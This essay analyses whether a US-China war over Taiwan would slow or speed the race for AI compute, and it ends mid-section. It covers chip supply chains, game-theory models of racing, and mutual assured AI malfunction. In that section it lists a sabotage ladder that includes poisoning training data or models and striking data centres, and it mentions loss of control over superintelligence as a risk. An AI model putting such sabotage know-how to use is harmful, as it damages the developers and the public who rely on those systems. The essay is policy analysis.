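# Whether war between major powers would slow or speed the race for AI computing power

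## What is being raced for, and what kinds of war are meant

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and much of that competition is over compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Compute is supplied by thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. Most of those chips come from Taiwan, an island about 160 kilometres off the Chinese coast that Beijing regards as part of China and that the United States might fight to defend. The United States, which leads the race, therefore gets its main input from the place where it is most likely to go to war with China. Some analysts expect the danger of war to slow both countries down, while others expect it to speed them up. Much of this disagreement comes from using "deters" for several different claims.

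### Why compute matters

Frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, takes an enormous amount of arithmetic to produce. About 40% of the growth in the compute used for training has come from using more chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from longer training runs, according to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI cited in Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Chips and the computing time to run them account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and the heads of most of the large companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get.

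The compute stock is the chips already installed, and the compute flow is the new chips added each year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the flow has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, chips from the last twelve months make up about 60% of all those ever shipped, and chips from the last two years about 84%. A country that stopped receiving chips would keep its stock, but within a year or two that stock would be small compared with that of a rival still buying. Chips also age, and Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years.

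### From blueprint to data centre

A design company draws up the circuits. Most design companies own no factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, which makes chips for other firms in factories called fabs. The fab prints the circuits onto wafers, thin discs of silicon, using machines whose extreme ultraviolet light can produce features smaller than a virus. The processor needs very fast memory beside it. Other companies make this high-bandwidth memory, which is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. Assemblers build these units into servers, and a data centre provides the electricity, cooling and networking. One chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, and chips that the grid cannot power sit in warehouses.

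| Step | Main companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD; Huawei | United States; China |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Wistron, Wiwynn, Inventec | Taiwan |
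| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States |

The five companies in the last row are the main hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies that pay for most AI data centres. They held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Taiwan matters more than its three appearances in the table suggest. It makes more than 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, which use the newest manufacturing processes, and even chips made in the United States have to go there for packaging, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. TSMC is building fabs in Arizona, but projects now under way would still leave the United States with only about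 10% of world chip output in 2030, according to Jacobs in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*.

A company can have its headquarters in one country and operate in another, and war affects the place where it operates. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) count nine positions in the AI supply chain for companies headquartered in Switzerland but only one for operations there. For Vietnam, they count one position by headquarters and four by operations. The same holds for the servers in American data centres. Mexico now supplies roughly a quarter of US imports of AI-related goods, about as much as Taiwan, according to Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*.

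China also controls part of the chip supply chain. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China has some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and that more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from there. China has a second, weaker supply chain as well. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it and its allies restrict sales of the machines and memory needed to make them. These export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, so Huawei's Ascend chips come from separate factories.

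### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of national compute are usually given in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its theoretical number of operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls this an imperfect proxy, and the high end of most of its ranges is about twice the low end.

Errors of that size would not erase the American lead. About 10% of all the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72% has gone to the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The lead is also growing. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter's account of the same data, puts the American share of new compute at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

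China's share is smaller when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. That figure omits smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's total; adding them would raise the share to perhaps 8%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two independent methods, though it claims confidence only in the order of magnitude. For comparison, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

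Chinese factories are unlikely to close this gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

The best American and Chinese models are much closer together than the two countries' hardware. Sebastian Raschka, an AI research engineer, measures a model's lag by how long ago a closed model first reached the same score on a fixed scale. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 against 368 for the American leader, Claude Fable 5.2, and that an American model had reached 337 some 93 days earlier. Other measures give both larger and smaller gaps. A US government agency's test in the spring put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out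 that the agency probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index showed a steady gap while the agency's results showed a widening one. In October, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found a Chinese model only 3% behind on one benchmark, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. A difference in score is hard to turn into time, so the 3% is little help in estimating how long China would need to catch up.

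Three to nine months is a fair estimate of the gap from this evidence, and it may be growing towards nine. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives two reasons. The US has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia renting computing time to Chinese companies, and American developers have got better at blocking distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

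A gap of months is still surprising when one side has seven times the compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold lead in compute is worth about one to two years, and describes a Chinese plan to hold the gap at that size, rather than at four to five years, by smuggling in chips and stealing American advances. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the leading American laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute, which may be one reason the measured gap is even smaller. In a shortage, a government that cared enough could move chips from ordinary commercial work to frontier training, and so keep frontier development going for a while as the supply shrank.

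### Total compute and each side's share

"Slowing the race" can mean that the world adds less compute or that one competitor loses ground to the other, and an event can do one without the other. Export controls mostly change each competitor's share of compute and hardly change the total. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that the factories that make AI chips have far more orders than they can fill, so a chip not made for China would almost certainly be made for an American customer instead.

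War could change both the total amount of compute being added and the balance between countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States adds 80 units of compute a year and China adds 8, and that a war cuts these to 20 and 4. Their combined new compute falls by almost three quarters, and the American advantage in new compute halves, from ten to one to five to one. Someone worried about the pace of AI would call that a slowdown, but a planner in Beijing might count it as a gain because the American advantage had shrunk.

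The example favours China because China may come to need Taiwan's fabs less than the United States does. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Chinese regulators are weighing a proposal to stop Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. But the war could just as easily hit China's chipmaking harder, which would move the shares the other way.

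### Four situations

*Rising tension* covers everything short of force, including threats, military exercises, export controls and contingency planning. This is the current situation. In May 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, warned Donald Trump of conflict if the United States mishandled the question of Taiwan. Jacobs reports that American officials have told technology executives in closed briefings that China is making plans to retake the island. However, the unclassified US intelligence assessment is that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable. Chip supplies continue under tension, so any effect on the race comes from what governments and companies expect to happen.

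In *a blockade of Taiwan*, Chinese ships and aircraft would stop traffic to and from the island. The fabs might be undamaged, but their chips could not leave, and memory from Korea and processors from the Arizona fabs could not get in for packaging. The supply of new AI chips would largely stop, though chips already in American and Chinese data centres would keep working. Supply could resume if the blockade ended.

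*A war between the United States and China over Taiwan* could destroy the fabs and kill or scatter the engineers who run them, and that damage would outlast the fighting. The war could also draw in other countries in the supply chain. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation", a legal designation that would allow Japan's forces to act. Data centres and power grids in the warring countries might become targets, which would put existing compute at risk as well as the supply of new chips.

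*A regional war that touches the supply chain* affects AI through energy, shipping, materials or investment while the two powers remain at peace with each other. The 2026 war in Iran, with its effective blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, is the obvious example. Such wars can be observed, but they are weak evidence about Taiwan because the Gulf makes none of the world's leading-edge chips.

### What "deters" can mean

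Deterrence is keeping someone from acting by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. Strictly, the claim that war deters the race means that the prospect of a war that has not happened leads governments or companies to buy fewer chips, build more slowly or accept limits. People who make this claim often shift to one of three others.

The race may make war more likely, for instance if a country that is falling behind decides to strike while it can. The race would then be a cause of war, which could be true whatever the answer to the question about deterrence.

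Once a war has begun, it may change a government's will to race, meaning how much money, risk and public hardship it will accept to get more compute. It may also change the means to race, meaning the chips, electricity and skilled people available. The two can move in opposite directions. A government at war might triple its AI budget and find no chips to buy. Its models would then improve more slowly, and an outside observer could easily mistake the shortage for restraint.

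There are three views on this. One is that a war over Taiwan would damage both powers so much that fear of it restrains how hard they race. Another is that governments in a conflict, or expecting one, pour money into AI and drop their caution, which speeds up the race. The third is that losing Taiwan's fabs would leave everyone with far less compute to race with, so what governments want matters little. All three could be true, because fear of war could restrain the race in peacetime, while war itself could strengthen the will to race and also cause the supply of chips to collapse.

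## The case that the cost of war restrains the race

A war between the United States and China would harm both countries more than almost anything else their governments could bring about. If racing for AI makes that war more likely, a government that takes the added risk into account will race less. This can happen without trust or an agreement between the two sides, but only if racing raises the chance of war by enough to matter and the people who decide how hard to race care about the harm.

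*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to think that racing raises the chance of war. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI capability is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. The paper's largest worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at almost all mental work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. A country that expected its rival to build either first might fear losing its independence for good. Rendall and colleagues also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. They are more doubtful that either power would attack just to stop the other's AI programme, since both have nuclear weapons and many leaders may dismiss superintelligence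 as science fiction.

### A model with two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, models the race as a game between two countries. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, where x is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost, c. This cost includes misuse of AI, loss of control over it and instability between great powers, so it already covers the danger of war.

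A country that accelerates while its rival holds back raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − x. It should therefore accelerate if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When this holds, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. When c is larger than the left-hand side, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

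To illustrate the effect of the cost of war with invented numbers, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. Accelerating alone is then worth 16 before costs. Suppose the other dangers of racing reduce that by 10, and the danger of war reduces it by another 10.

| What the countries do | Payoffs without the cost of war (c = 10) | Payoffs with it (c = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 each | 60 each |
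| One accelerates alone | 66 for the faster, 34 for the slower | 56 for the faster, 24 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 40 each |

Without the cost of war, a country whose rival holds back gets 66 by accelerating and 60 by holding back, so it accelerates. With the cost of war, it would get only 56 by accelerating, which deters it, so it holds back.

If its rival is already accelerating, a country gets 40 by joining in and 24 by holding back, with the cost of war included. The difference of 16 is the same as it was without the cost of war, because the rival's decision has already exposed both countries to the danger and slowing down does not remove it. Even raising c to 1,000 would leave the difference at 16. In this model, the cost of war can restrain a race only before either country starts accelerating.

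That result assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger of war, an assumption Abraham and colleagues say future work could change. If two racers made war much more likely than one, and the extra cost exceeded 16, a country would do better to slow down even while its rival sped up. But war might instead be most likely when one country is pulling far ahead and the other is getting desperate. The country behind could then make war less likely by speeding up, so fear of war would be a reason to race.

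Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives. Countries earn returns from ordinary AI while they wait, so the more a country gains in the meantime by accelerating, the higher the cost needed to deter it. Suppose a round is a year, AGI has a one-in-five chance of arriving in it, and the country that accelerates alone earns 2 more each year than it would at the baseline pace. The cost needed to deter it rises from 16 to 24, so the c of 20 in the table would no longer be enough.

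### When a bigger prize makes war more likely

The RAND model treats the prize and the danger as separate numbers, but Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that they rise together. They argue against an American crash programme for superintelligence modelled on the Manhattan Project. They accept its supporters' premises that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

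Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it undermined a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A rival that expected this would have a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, and that reason would grow stronger as the case for racing did. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

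Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be little reason to race against it. The project might stay secret, but its energy use, supply chains and staff would be hard to hide. Or the rival might think it could still win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Espionage could keep the race close, but then the leader's spending would partly fund its rival's progress.

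They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as RAND's coordination game. In their example, each country gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing alone is much worse than mutual restraint, so a country races only if it expects the other to. A reliable way for each to check whether the other is racing could therefore prevent the race.

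However, another of their examples shows that fear does little to restrain a government without such checks. In it, an American government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. On these numbers, it should go ahead.

The argument also depends on AI producing a sudden leap in military power. If AI improves gradually, rivals can keep up, and there is less reason to race or to attack. Katzke and Futerman say a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing for superintelligence. Their argument is therefore much stronger against an all-out superintelligence project than against buying more chips.

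### When a pause would be in a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a selfish government to stop racing. In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause work on superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and the harm from a catastrophe is C. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The researchers base the 15% loosely on expert surveys.

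Let P be a country's chance of winning if both make the same choice, s the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), and σ the uncertainty about how superintelligence can be built. Racing gives a speed advantage of B = (1 − s)/σ. A country should then pause while its rival pauses if

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1,

and it should pause while its rival races if

C ≥ sW(1 − P)(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

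The table applies these formulas to five cases. C is a multiple of the value of a safe win, so a C of 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Unless a row gives other values, W is 1, meaning the loser gets nothing, and σ is 0.1.

| Case | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched countries | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Evenly matched, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
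| Evenly matched, loser gets 30% of the prize (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with a 90% chance of winning | Pauses at any C | 1.0 |
| Laggard with a 10% chance of winning | 3.7 | 16.8 |

In this model, two evenly matched countries will keep to a mutual pause if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Either would pause alone only if the catastrophe would be far worse than that. When one country is well ahead, it has little to gain from cutting corners, but the laggard still has a reason to gamble. The leader then pauses and the laggard races if a catastrophe would be between 1.0 and 3.7 times as bad as victory is good. If the United States is the clear leader, China is therefore the harder country to deter.

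War would affect the race differently from loss of control over superintelligence, the catastrophe considered here. A country that pauses while its rival races still lowers the risk of losing control, because it might win anyway and would then build superintelligence safely. But pausing doesn't lower the risk of war if the rival's racing has already created it. If both countries faced an expected loss from war equal to a fifth of the prize whenever either of them raced, evenly matched countries would keep to a mutual pause even if loss of control did no harm, but the threshold for pausing against a racing rival would stay at 8.9.

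Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are closer to being met, and they cite opinion polls, open letters from experts and government summits. This evidence is about fear of losing control, and little of it concerns fear of war. Some of the politics also works against a pause. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to a statement that W equals 1. The model also has only two players, who move once and agree on the size of C, and the race ends when one of them wins.

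### A break-even calculation

The size of the deterrent is easier to judge in money. For a government, racing harder pays if

(added chance of winning × value of winning) > (extra spending + added chance of war × loss from war).

A war over Taiwan would cost the United States 6.6% of GDP in the first year, or about $2 trillion, according to economic modelling. If racing harder raised the chance of that war by five percentage points, the expected loss would rise by $100 billion. That is half of the $200 billion that Goldman Sachs expected yearly private investment in AI to reach, in a 2023 forecast cited by Abraham and colleagues. Actual spending has since far exceeded that forecast.

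The expected gain from racing harder can be much larger than the expected loss from war. Abraham and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI could bring the world benefits of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year. Suppose that winning the race is worth $10 trillion to the United States, and that racing harder raises its chance of winning by ten points and costs an extra $300 billion. These three numbers are invented, though $10 trillion is only about half of one year's benefits on that estimate. The expected gain is $1 trillion, or $700 billion after the extra spending. An expected war loss of $100 billion would reduce that $700 billion by only a seventh.

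To cancel the $700 billion, either the added risk or the loss has to be far larger.

| Loss if war comes | Added chance of war that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| $2 trillion, the first-year estimate | 35 percentage points |
| $6 trillion, three such years | 12 points |
| $30 trillion, about a year of US output | 2.3 points |
| $300 trillion, about ten years of US output | 0.23 points |

If the added risk stays fixed at five points, the loss would have to reach $14 trillion, nearly half of a year's output. A conventional war might do that much damage over many years, but the first-year estimate is far lower.

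The risk of nuclear escalation can make the expected cost of racing larger than the gain. Suppose a war over Taiwan had a one-in-ten chance of turning nuclear, and a nuclear war would cost the United States $300 trillion. The expected loss from war would rise from $2 trillion to about $32 trillion. A five-point rise in the chance of war would then cost $1.6 trillion, more than twice the gain from racing. A 4% chance of escalation would be enough to cancel the gain. If the cost of war deters a government from racing, the main reason is probably fear of nuclear weapons, with lost trade and output playing a small part.

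But nuclear weapons also make both countries more careful to avoid war. If that caution cut the added risk from five percentage points to two, the expected loss would fall to about $640 billion, slightly less than the gain from racing. The value of winning is also uncertain, and someone who expects superintelligence to decide who runs the world will put it far above $10 trillion. At $30 trillion, the gain from racing would exceed even the $1.6 trillion expected loss from five points of added nuclear risk.

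The least certain number is the added chance of war. The two countries might fight over Taiwan even if AI did not exist, and racing does not cause that part of the risk. There is also little sign that either government is holding back for fear of war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026, Mazarr finds that American officials assume they can stay ahead and that most Chinese experts do not think a moment of profound disadvantage is approaching. Meanwhile, the amount of new compute has kept growing fast, which does not look like restraint, though it might have grown even faster without the danger of war.

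### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists want to make the danger of racing more immediate. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

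MAIM begins when one country starts a project that could give it lasting dominance. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. If this made research only ten times faster overall, ten years of progress would take one year. A rival would want to stop such a project because it would be at the other country's mercy if the project succeeded, and everyone would be in danger if the builders lost control. The rival would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a country that expected this would not start one.

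The sabotage can escalate in five steps:

1. Spies read AI developers' messages and get into their devices and buildings.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage training data or the model itself, or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks hit data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons physically destroy data centres or power plants.
5. The attacker strikes many data centres at once, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

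Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes on data centres will probably be unnecessary, and that no country can easily protect itself. A data centre above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, and one deep underground could take three to five times as long to build. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to tell each other in advance what steps they would take, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services.

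In the break-even calculation, MAIM mostly reduces the gain from extra spending, because spending more hardly improves the chance of winning if a rival can wreck the project. The later steps also raise the chance of war. But the threat applies to bids for superintelligence, not to most of the compute race. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more AI chips at home so that it can compete. The standoff could work as they intend while both countries kept buying as many chips as they could.

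The threat of attack can restrain the race only if each government knows roughly what the other is building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible mistakes. American intelligence might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss an advance that came from better algorithms and needed few extra chips, as when DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government that fears missing such an advance will be tempted to strike on weak evidence. More spying also carries a risk, because the access needed to measure a rival's progress can be used to steal its work.

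Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to push countries into accepting inspections. MIRI, a research institute that favours stopping advanced AI development, had already called this reasoning circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), because a threat needs a limit that the threatening side can monitor, and the monitoring would come only after the threat had succeeded.

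**Knowing when to attack.** Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, so a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a clear enough limit, and that most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that a vague threat can work. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is imperfect, though, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while outsiders might not notice a laboratory going from mostly automated to fully automated research.

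**Whether sabotage would work**

MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers who discover a damaged training run can restart from an earlier copy. In the war games that MIRI's David Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese sabotage commonly slowed both programmes but never halted AI development. Such sabotage would still slow the race, but by reducing the countries' ability to race rather than their willingness. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

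Hendrycks and Khoja quote a more basic objection from an earlier RAND commentary that Mazarr co-wrote. A country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would from being sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats could still steer a determined country away from the most dangerous methods and make it spend time and money on protection. This is reasonable, but they concede a good deal, since the original proposal said that no power would dare to try.

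**Whether the threat would cause a war.** The 2018 review of American nuclear policy said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case its threat of sabotage would not be credible. Mazarr and his colleagues fear that if both sides believed the threats, the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Better computer security could make this worse. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) is sympathetic to deterrence as an alternative to racing, but warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage by other means, only missile strikes would be left to threaten. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the country seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that gradual escalation would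 give it time to back down.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney later put rough odds on the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. The inputs are one analyst's judgements, but the result seems fair given how many things have to go right. A delay is therefore plausible enough to take seriously, but too unlikely to rely on.

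Some critics would rather make attacks pointless. Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States spread out and protect its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, and aims partly to avoid disrupting American technological progress. These plans might well make war less likely, but they would also make racing safer, so fear of war would restrain the race less.

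### Companies do not pay for the war

All of these models treat a country as one decision-maker. In the United States, though, private companies buy most of the chips and decide how quickly to train new models. Abraham and colleagues leave out companies' tactics and assume that governments guide the choices companies make.

A company's own calculation is very different. Suppose that one hyperscaler's decision to race harder raises the chance of war by one percentage point, and that war would cost the country $2 trillion, of which the company would bear $100 billion. The expected cost is $20 billion for the country but only $1 billion for the company. The company therefore has reason to ignore 95% of the expected cost it creates, much as a factory may ignore most of the harm from its smoke. These numbers are invented, and one percentage point is probably far too high for a single company.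 Large AI companies depend on Taiwan's chips and would suffer badly in a war over the island, but this gives any one of them little reason to slow down, because its competitors would buy the chips instead and the danger of war would hardly change.

A government that feared war could make companies account for the risk, for example by taxing or limiting the largest training runs. Delaney expects the US government to become more involved if China starts sabotaging American AI. MIRI describes the opposite possibility, in which officials leave companies alone because they fear any interference could make the country lose its lead. Delaney also thinks treating a country as one decision-maker is more accurate for China than for the United States. If that is right, fear of war could restrain Chinese developers more directly than American ones, even though the Americans are ahead.

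## The case that conflict speeds the race

In the break-even calculation, the drawback of racing harder was that it made war more likely. Once a war has begun, the only part of that drawback left is the risk of making the war worse. Winning the race also becomes more valuable. A government that would spend an extra $300 billion on AI in peacetime might spend several times as much if it thought AI could decide the war.

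War also gives governments more freedom to act. Legislatures pass budgets they would have rejected a year earlier. Officials drop safety rules that slow new weapons, and they can order companies to serve the military first. A laboratory that wants to stop training for six months of safety tests has to justify the delay to a country whose soldiers are dying, and many people will call it disloyal. Those who expect conflict to speed up the race think preparing for war has the same effects, but weaker.

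### Fear of a rival's compute

In a security dilemma, the measures one country takes for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. Compute is prone to this because the chips that run a customer-service chatbot can also search a rival's networks for weaknesses, so a Chinese analyst who counts American data centres cannot tell what they are for. Data centres also take a long time to plan and build, so each government has to respond to what it thinks its rival will have in a few years. An official who guesses too low will probably get more blame than one who guesses too high.

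A simple model shows how this adds up. Suppose each of two countries wants 10 units of new compute a year for its own purposes, plus k units for every unit its rival adds. If they are equally fearful, both settle at

10/(1 − k).

When k is 0.5, each country adds 20 units. If tension raises k to 0.8 for both, each adds 50, although neither needs more compute for its own purposes and neither has gained on the other. If k rises to 0.8 only in the United States, both countries still add more than 20 units. The United States adds 30 and China adds 25, although China is no more fearful than before. If k reached 1 on both sides, no amount would satisfy either, and the build-up would stop only when they ran out of money or chips.

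American officials cite competition with China as a reason to invest in AI faster. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said the United States had to stay ahead of China on chips, power and capital to keep its lead of six to twelve months (The Cipher Brief, *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*). In August, Pentagon officials privately urged Republican senators to fund faster AI investment because China was advancing (Gökmen, *Pentagon seeks 4th budget reconciliation package on military funds*, 2026). Chinese analysts also follow American policy closely. In June, Donald Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and within three weeks a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis of the order, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

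But none of this gives a value for k. Companies buy most American chips, and they do so mainly because they expect customers. Fear of China explains the Pentagon's requests much better than the hyperscalers' orders.

### What wartime research achieved

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of what a frightened government can do. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938, and physicists saw at once that a bomb might be possible. *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (Ruttan, 2006) describes a considerable delay before the US Army took charge in June 1942. The Army then set up a system of laboratories, built three new cities, and tested a bomb 37 months after taking charge. The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of US economic output in 1945.

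AI companies probably already spend the equivalent of a Manhattan Project every year without a war. Even the $200 billion a year that Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 would be about 0.7% of current US output. A war could still raise that spending, but nowhere near as sharply as the Second World War raised spending on nuclear research, which went from almost nothing to enough to build three new cities.

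The bomb was one part of a much larger research effort. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) collects the records of all 2,254 contracts that the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) gave to companies and universities. The contracts were worth more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars and helped produce radar, mass-produced penicillin and early electronic computing. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war or in recent times. The prospect of war was enough to start the effort, which began in June 1940, a year and a half before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

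To measure the lasting effect, Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county. They calculated what share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 came from OSRD-funded research, and followed patenting from 1930 to 1970. Before 1940, patenting grew no faster in the clusters that would later get more OSRD research than in those that would get less, but afterwards it grew faster. Clusters with twice the OSRD share had about 20% more patents by 1960, relative to pre-war levels, and 30% more by 1970. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no funding.

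This is good evidence that wartime research changed what Americans invented and where. It is weaker evidence that the research increased the total amount of invention, because some of the growth in funded clusters may have come from inventors who moved there from elsewhere. Gross and Sampat also find that American patenting in the funded technologies outpaced foreign patenting after the war, which suggests that relocation doesn't explain all of the growth.

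In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell back to their pre-war level and did not rise sharply again until the 1950s. The Office of Scientific Research and Development chose projects that would help win the current war. It put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because rockets seemed more likely to be useful in a later war. A government at war would probably treat AI the same way, funding models that could help within a year or two. But it might take chips and researchers away from a superintelligence project that looked ten years off. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat caution against generalising too far from the Second World War.

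**Whether military money displaces private money**

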